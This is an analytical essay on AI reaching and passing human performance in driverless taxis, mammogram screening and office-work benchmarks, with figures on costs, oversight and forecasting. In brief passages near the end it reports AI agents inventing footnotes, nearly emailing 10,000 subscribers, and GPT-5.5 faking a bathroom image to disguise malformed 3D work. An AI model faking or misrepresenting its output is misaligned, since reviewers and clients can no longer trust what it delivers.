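By the end of 2015 Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Even Waymo's first million driverless miles were too few to show whether its cars were safer than the average car. They had two collisions serious enough to report to the police, compared with 3.3 for the average car over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as the average car would have two or fewer such collisions about 36% of the time.

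A driverless car's safety is hardest to measure when the car is about as safe as a human driver. Proving a 5% reduction in deaths takes 215 billion miles of driving, about 20 times as many as proving a 20% reduction. If a car prevents most injuries, a company can prove it within a few million miles. A company therefore can't show from crash data that its cars have just reached human level, and may only find out after they are well past it.

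Rare failures are also hard to fix. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, its engineers get 1,000 examples in a million miles. After two tenfold improvements, they get ten. These improvements are equal steps on the log-odds scale, but after each one the engineers need ten times as many miles to collect the same number of examples. Simulation can supply more examples if engineers think of the right situations. The remaining situations also tend to be stranger, because engineers have already dealt with the common ones. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* mentions Waymos that drove onto train tracks, into an armed police standoff and past stopped school buses, and many that stood still in busy streets during a San Francisco power cut.

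### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without a driver for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash that fits a category, whoever was at fault.

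| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types for all US operators of driverless cars, a method that doesn't depend on mileage, and found a pattern consistent with Waymo's results.

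Waymo's staff did the analysis, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober professional. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury rate is fairly similar in the two cities.

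Some of the advantage comes from cars driving empty, with no occupants who could be hurt. This can't explain most of the result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by just as much. The results also provide no evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas, and little about freeways.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. Its total is just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly fail the test. They warned that the human death rate could keep falling as vehicle design improved, which would raise the number of miles needed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate instead rose to about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

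### What an empty seat still costs

Driverless taxis still need people, but far fewer per car. When a car can't work out what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. A car that can stop safely on its own can wait a few seconds for the answer, so one assistant can serve many cars. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks, which pull over safely if nobody answers. The ability to stop and wait therefore saves a great deal of labour without improving how well the car drives.

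In 2023 Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. China long required about one for every three, as Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* notes. If an hour of an assistant's time costs $30 (an assumed figure), the cost per car changes like this:

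| Arrangement | Cars per person | Labour cost per car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1 | $30 |
| China's former rule | 3 | $10 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | $1.50–$2.00 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | $0.70 |

Nearly all the saving comes from the first few steps. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, made the same point. Gizmodo reported him saying that Cruise's cars received help 2–4% of the time and that reducing this much further would save little money. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also argues that frequent help does not hurt commercial viability. On Vogt's figures, an average of 0.3 to 0.8 of an assistant's 15 to 20 cars would need help at any moment, so one assistant could usually keep up unless something like a power cut confused many cars at once.

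Remote assistants were only a small part of Cruise's staff. *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (New York Times, 2023) reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. An ordinary taxi that runs two shifts a day needs about two drivers, so at equal pay Cruise's support staff would have cost three quarters as much as the drivers they replaced.

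It is harder to say how much help current cars need, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen materially and that the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Assistants can cause errors as well as correct them. Markey's office describes one case in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

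Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of what its assistants cost per ride. In February 2026 its cars drove about 4 million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock, each hour of an assistant's time covered about 340 miles and 34 rides. At $30 an hour, that is 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. A taxi driver earning the same wage and averaging 15 miles an hour would cost $2 a mile.

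The other costs are less visible:

- **Vehicle and sensors.** Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day, so every $50,000 spent on a car and its equipment adds roughly 14 cents a mile over five years.
- **Mapping.** The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that Waymo and Cruise spent years driving around San Francisco with people at the wheel to collect data and map the city. This cost is mostly fixed for each city, so it falls per ride as the service grows.
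- **Cleaning, charging and depots.** Ride-hailing drivers usually do this work themselves, or pay for it. In Nashville, Waymo's partner Lyft maintains, charges and cleans the cars for a fee per available vehicle, and has opened an 80,000-square-foot depot, according to Sriram, in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.
- **Insurance.** Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. The reductions were almost as large against drivers of new cars with modern safety features. This should make insurance cheaper, though insurers have less to go on in a new city with different roads and weather.

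A company has to recover these costs from the miles that carry passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passengers. This makes the cost per passenger mile almost twice the cost per mile driven. Human drivers also cover empty miles between rides, so Waymo's disadvantage is only the difference between its share of empty miles and theirs.

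Nobody outside the company can say whether the rides make money. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes but not its cost per mile, and Alphabet has reported Waymo's results together with those of its other ventures. Fares don't show this either, since a company that wants to grow may charge less than its costs. Waymo's spending suggests that it expects a profit. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, after borrowing $5 billion. Lyft's finance chief, who also has an interest in the business, told Sriram that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale.

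### Did progress slow, or was the threshold higher?

One explanation for the delay is that forecasters extrapolated from easy driving, and progress slowed when only rare situations were left. The other is that the cars improved roughly as expected but had to become much safer than the average driver before anyone would let them drive alone.

Cruise's history supports the idea of a high threshold. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged the person 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's licence, and The Star (2024) reports that the company then paused operations nationwide, lost its chief executive and laid off a quarter of its workforce. If a human taxi driver had caused such an injury, the firm's other drivers could have kept working. The loss from one error was therefore far larger for Cruise than for a taxi firm with human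 drivers, so Cruise needed far higher reliability before it could safely do without them. But California also accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of the video it first showed regulators, so the crash alone may not explain the punishment.

Waymo faces similar pressure despite its far lower crash rates. US officials began investigating the company after its cars passed stopped school buses, and Texas introduced rules on licensing and emergency plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports.

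Legal limits can't explain the whole delay, though. Waymo was already running some cars with nobody inside in 2017, but took more than five years to reach its first million driverless miles. If its cars had been ready, Waymo could have expanded much sooner where the law allowed. More likely, they weren't ready, or Waymo couldn't yet tell whether they were.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose that in 2015 a car without a safety driver would have crashed every 5,000 miles, and that this distance doubled every year. The car would match the average driver's 300,000 miles in about 2021. If the public insisted on a car ten times safer than the average driver, it would have to wait until 2024, a little over three years longer. But if the car had really crashed every 500 miles in 2015, it would not have matched the average driver until 2024. The delay is the same in both cases, and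 nobody could measure the starting point well from 1.3 million supervised miles.

The cars seem to have kept improving after they passed the average driver. Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% at about 57 million miles, 90% at 127 million and 95% at 271 million. These figures rest on a handful of crashes and a changing mix of cities, but they show no sign of progress stalling at human level. A high threshold is therefore the better explanation for the later years of the delay. For the 2010s, it may be impossible to tell which explanation is right, because the forecasts were based on successful test drives rather than measured crash rates. A car can complete thousands of such drives while it is still much more dangerous than a human driver.

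## Breast-cancer screening: the machine matches the expert and the expert stays

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

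Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). The US labour bureau expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

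None of this shows that AI increased the demand for radiologists. Americans got older and more of them gained health insurance, and by one 2024 estimate that Mousa cites, only 48% of radiologists used AI. The Decoder reports that Hinton now says he was too quick and looked too narrowly at image analysis. But his ten-year estimate was not far off for image analysis itself, at least in breast screening.

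### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested whether AI could take over most of the second readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the trial's main result.

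The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists had to read the scan before switching the marks on. They were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

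| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings (approximate) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its purpose.

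The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit to patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, that drop should have been much larger. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught, or that would never have done harm. The findings in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) are somewhat reassuring, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise.

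The human standard in this trial was high, since fourteen of the sixteen breast radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images. But the trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it, so it did not measure how well the AI would do alone.

### What a 44% cut is worth

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported a 44.3% cut in reading workload after about 80,000 women had enrolled. The cut was 44.2% in the full trial. These figures count readings, including those at the meetings where two radiologists settle difficult cases. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues suggest assuming 50 readings an hour to estimate it.

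Per 1,000 women, ordinary screening took 2,075 readings and AI-supported screening took 1,155. The difference is 920 readings, or about 18 hours of a radiologist's time if a reading takes as long with AI as without it. If the AI's marks and the lack of a colleague made each reading take 20% longer, the saving would be 14 hours. Readings would have to take 80% longer to eliminate the saving.

Assuming a radiologist costs $200 an hour, the 18 hours are worth about $3,700, or $3.70 per woman. A programme that bought the software only to save labour could pay at most that much per scan, including installation and monitoring. Earlier detection of cancer is a separate benefit and may be worth far more.

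A better program could save few additional readings under the same rules. As long as one radiologist reads every scan, 1,000 women need at least 1,000 readings, so the largest possible saving is 1,075 readings, and the trial achieved 86% of that. Those 1,000 required readings are equivalent to the fixed review cost in the $100 example.

The saving in staff time was also small. The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings over 20 months, which is about 970 hours at the assumed reading speed. That is roughly a third of one full-time post, in a unit where 16 radiologists shared the work.

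### The rest of the job

Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening scans a year. At 50 an hour, 5,000 scans take 100 hours, or about one-sixteenth of a 1,600-hour working year. Radiologists also examine the women they call back, take biopsies and discuss cases with other doctors. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

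Suppose AI cut all image reading by 44%, the reduction in the Swedish trial. A hospital where reading takes 36% of radiologists' time would save 16% of their hours. If its workload then grew by 19%, it would need as many radiologists as before. US radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, so growth at that rate could offset the saving within a few years.

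The 36% figure is old, however, and doesn't describe every radiologist. A reader commenting on Mousa's essay points out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Automating scan reading would threaten jobs like that much more directly.

Faster reading can create more work for radiologists. Mousa gives the example of hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologist lost a job. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors who got results sooner ordered more scans, including whole-body CT scans they had once reserved for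 exceptional injuries.

This effect is probably weaker in breast screening, where public programmes decide who is invited and how often. Sweden would have to screen 80% more often to restore the lost reading hours. Several countries are considering wider age ranges, which would add some scans, but a lower cost per reading is only one of the factors health authorities consider.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

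Even a program that never made a mistake might not replace the radiologist in the United States. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Suppose a hospital receives $50 for interpreting a scan and the radiologist's time costs $20. Without the radiologist, the hospital would save $20 but lose the $50 payment, however accurate the program was.

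Liability has a similar effect. Missed and mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and Mousa quotes standard insurance wording that covers only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed. Without that coverage, a hospital would bear the whole cost of an error, which raises *L*, the loss from an error that gets through, in the break-even formula for the machine but not for the person. Lång and colleagues also cite established medical and legal requirements as one reason for leaving the final decision to a radiologist.

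Insurers have some grounds for treating software differently. A fault in a widely used program could harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a careless radiologist harms only their own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sets a higher standard for programs that work without a doctor. Their makers must show that the software rejects scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones. Assistive programs only have to match the performance of products already on the market.

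These barriers can be overcome, but doing so costs money. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, has been used without a doctor in the United States since 2018. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and sends poor images to a specialist. Its maker carries liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow the instructions. The price of the software therefore includes the losses from its errors.

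People disagree about how many radiologists AI would replace if the rules changed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI isn't ready to do this at scale. Mousa's evidence supports some caution, since a program's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that didn't supply its training data.

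### Why adding a person can make the result worse

Keeping a radiologist on every case would be a safe precaution if a person with AI always did at least as well as either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw background information about the patient. Background information improved diagnoses, but AI predictions did not consistently do so.

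The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases and a radiologist in 80%, their errors are independent, and each answer is yes or no. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the program is right in 18 of those and the radiologist in 8. If the radiologist settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair is right 85% of the time, which is worse than the program alone. To beat the program, the radiologist has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly.

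Now suppose the program is right in 98% of the easier cases, which make up 70% of the total, and in 71% of the rest. If it decides the easier cases and the radiologist decides the others without seeing its answer, accuracy is about 93%. That is higher than either achieves alone, and the radiologist reads only 30% of the scans. The arrangement depends on how well the program can identify the cases it is less accurate on.

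People can also trust a machine too much. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment with an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. The gap was widest where the program had missed the cancer, apparently because readers assumed an unmarked film showed no cancer.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, pairs of radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support they found 284 cancers instead of 307, but false alarms fell from 124 to 53. Whether AI support improved their readings depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

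The Swedish trial is the best evidence that a person and a machine can work well together. It used the program both to decide how many radiologists should read each scan and to advise them. No group used the program for only one of these purposes, so the trial can't show which produced the gain.

The study shows why radiologists should keep reading the riskiest scans. The program gave 3,800 women a score of 10, but radiologists called back only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. Calling back everyone with a 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

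### Scans that no radiologist reads

At the other end of the scale, radiologists spent most of their time finding almost nothing. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by risk score in their interim analysis, and the assumed reading speed turns them into hours:

| Risk score | Share of scans | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | 6 | 100 hours |
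| 8–9 | 16% | 30 | 4 hours |
| 10 (read twice) | 7% | 208 | 33 minutes |

At $200 an hour, reading the low-risk scans costs about $20,000 per cancer found. A health service might well pay that to catch a cancer early, but it is more than twice what programmes already pay for each extra cancer found by a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, which comes to about 45 hours of extra reading, or $9,000, for each one.

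If the program had cleared scores of 1 to 7 by itself, screening 1,000 women would have taken about 390 readings, or 8 hours. The saving over ordinary double reading would have risen from 18 hours to 34. In the interim analysis, screening would have found 238 cancers in the AI group instead of 244, still more than the 203 in the similarly sized control group. These numbers are small and come from a retrospective calculation, and some of the six women whose cancers would have been missed might have been called back anyway because they reported symptoms.

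A later trial compared such an arrangement with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. AI cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI strategy cut workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers. Recalls rose by about 14% in one comparison, and follow-up examinations would use up some of the time saved.

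Similar results exist for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of published studies, found that programs could handle an average of 42% of images alone and detected 97.8% of abnormal ones. The share they could handle alone ranged from 15% to almost 100%, largely because some studies included ordinary patients and others included groups with far more disease.

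In September 2026 the German company Vara announced the first European approval for a program that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The approval covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must still read every scan that the program doesn't clear. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study didn't test this use, because radiologists read every scan and could choose whether to use the AI for support. Adoption will depend on national guidelines, and Vara itself expects no screening programme to switch immediately.

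The approval removes one legal obstacle and changes people's role. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. As with Waymo's remote assistants, a few people would oversee many cases. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of such medical systems from August 2028, and Vara argues that its monitoring provides that oversight.

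Missed cancers are harder to monitor than recalls, because a woman whose scan the program wrongly clears may not have symptoms for a year or two. A screening programme could find out sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. If one in 5,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist would find, a sample of 50,000 should contain about ten, and a doubling to twenty would be noticeable. Reading the sample would take 1,000 hours. Vara's customers together screen more than 250,000 women a month, so they could collect 50,000 cleared scans in about a week. The Swedish sites would need about a year and would have to read nearly all their low-risk scans.

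## Office work: parity on test tasks and the shape of the remaining climb

Office work rarely has a check like the one in cancer screening, where a missed cancer usually comes to light within a few years and can be counted as an error. Two good accountants may present the same figures in quite different reports without either being wrong. Researchers therefore compare AI with office workers by asking other members of the profession whose work they prefer.

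### Parity with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval uses comparisons of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues picked 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy and asked professionals in them, with an average of 14 years' experience, to supply tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that the professional produced. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

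A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better. A score of 50% usually counts as parity. That threshold slightly favors the model, because a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50% if some comparisons ended in ties. The grading is also noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

On Patwardhan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 13.7%, and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored nearly three times as much, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9%, so models passed parity in the last months of that year.

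Patwardhan and colleagues described progress up to GPT-5 as roughly linear. Extending a straight line through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gives a forecast of about 46% for December 2025, and doing the same in log-odds gives 48%. The choice of curve changes the forecast by only about 2 points, but both forecasts are more than 20 points too low because the next few releases improved faster than the earlier trend.

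Parity makes tasks cheaper, but by less than the test scores suggest. With an expert reviewing every output and redoing the failures, GPT-5 made the average task 1.18 times cheaper. If the reviewer accepted 70.9% of the work and other costs stayed the same, the task would be 1.9 times cheaper by the same formula. Even a perfect model could make it only about 4.2 times cheaper, because the review would still cost $86, compared with the original $361 for the task.

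Some of the early failures were easy to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its files as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Part of the gap between the model and the professionals was therefore poor presentation, which an employer could correct without waiting for a better model.

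Recent scores mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the tasks into a test, GDPval-AA v2, and ranks models in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1,861 points for Claude Opus 5, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in September 2026 but scored about 45 points below its predecessor on the office tasks. It took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

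An Elo scale has no upper limit, so such a test can keep ranking models long after they have passed people. It is less useful to an employer than the original score. A lead of 100 points over another model doesn't show how often a professional would have done the job better, or how bad the worst results are.

### Whole freelance projects

In October 2025, when the best model was close to parity on GDPval, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The test contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average (median 11.5) and cost $633 on average (median $200).

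The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Human-level performance here means matching one experienced freelancer on one project. That sounds like GDPval's standard, but the tasks differ. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's as common to many professions, such as writing and web search, whereas theirs include a lot of design, video, audio and architecture.

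| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first figure comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the second from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the third from Scale Labs' October ranking. The latest figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report.

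Better models account for only part of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the testers allowed $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and up to 24 hours. They also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the money ran out. A firm could do the same, so the higher scores are realistic, but they measure a model together with its budget and tools.

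The test's makers announced in November that the score was doubling every three months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this can't last, because no score can exceed 100%. At that pace, it would pass 100% by March 2027. Other curves have been no more reliable. A straight line from the launch to July predicted 20% for October, which was almost exactly right, while a straight line in log-odds predicted 27%. A month later, a new model reached 41%, far above both.

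Agents do best at making sound effects, logos and reports, and at looking up data. They still struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. In the early results, evaluators described 46% of the failed projects as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete. Some projects failed in more than one way.

Checking this kind of work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open the files and decide whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until its decisions matched those of human evaluators on work by older models. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. So about 65% of its approvals were wrong, or more if it also rejected some of the good work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the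 3D model to see that it was crude and malformed. A firm that used such a judge for review would have cut its review cost, but most of the work it accepted would have been bad.

Under the break-even formula, whether a 41% success rate is enough depends on the price of the project and the cost of the attempt. If the attempt costs $50 and the check an assumed $30, AI with review pays above a success rate of 40% on the median $200 project and 13% on one at the average price. If the attempt costs $150, the thresholds rise to 90% and 28%. Most attempts cost less than these $50 and $150 limits, but agents still pay first on expensive projects, provided that they fail no more often on those than on cheap ones.

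### What tidy tasks leave out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one message, whereas at work, finding out what someone wants is often a large part of the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client.

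Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial without these restrictions. In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to hand three pieces of work over to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

The first task was to rebuild a web page that lets readers experiment with an economic model of more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, a programming agent, quickly produced a working page, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the real model. The second was to write a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent couldn't copy the text properly.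 Another copied the text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than 10,000 subscribers.

The trial covers costs that a test score omits. In the second task, a reviewer wrote 40 comments on a draft that remained unusable, so the review effort was wasted. The break-even formula assumes that a failed attempt costs only the attempt and the check. If a reviewer tries to fix the work before giving up on it, failure costs more, and AI has to succeed more often before it pays. In the third task, one wrong click could cause a loss out of proportion to the value of the work, so someone had to watch the agent throughout.

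The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing the first task by the end of 2026, 5% for the second and 10% for the third. They expected the chance to reach 50% in late 2027 for the first task, around the turn of 2029 for the second and in mid-2028 for the third. These were one person's judgements of three tasks, and Epoch does not appear to have published a repeat with newer models.

Other evidence suggests that at least the first forecast was too cautious. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* described giving Claude Fable 5.2 a small keyboard with no public instructions for reprogramming it. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games for the keyboard. The article still reports areas where the model falls well behind people, but no longer mainly because of the simple errors and invented facts that spoiled the February results.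 For work that moves between programs, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows. That is a big improvement on garbled footnotes, though a firm would still want someone to check the work before publishing it. Writing is harder to judge because there is no comparable score for whether an editor would rather fix a draft or start again.

Models are also learning to deal with incomplete instructions. Scale Labs tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. The best agent scored about 80% in October, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%.

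### A rising tide

GDPval covers 44 occupations, while Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, set out to cover nearly all office-type tasks in the US economy and study how AI progress spreads across them. They contrast two patterns, crashing waves and rising tides. In a crashing wave, AI success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement takes a narrow group of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In a rising tide, success depends little on task length, so each improvement raises it slightly on all tasks. The evaluation group METR had found that success fell steeply with length on software tasks.

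Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select the 63% of O\*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least a tenth. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated five answers each, without knowing that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, a 7 means a manager would find the work just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality.

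The main results count a rating of 7 as success, so the standard is an acceptable worker rather than a typical one. The first version of the study, from spring 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate of leading models rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continued, models would succeed on 80–95% of attempts at most text-based tasks by 2029.

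A revision based on 60,845 ratings collected up to July 2026 shows slightly slower improvement. Success rose from 60% to 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half, and the forecast for 2030 is now 88–97%.

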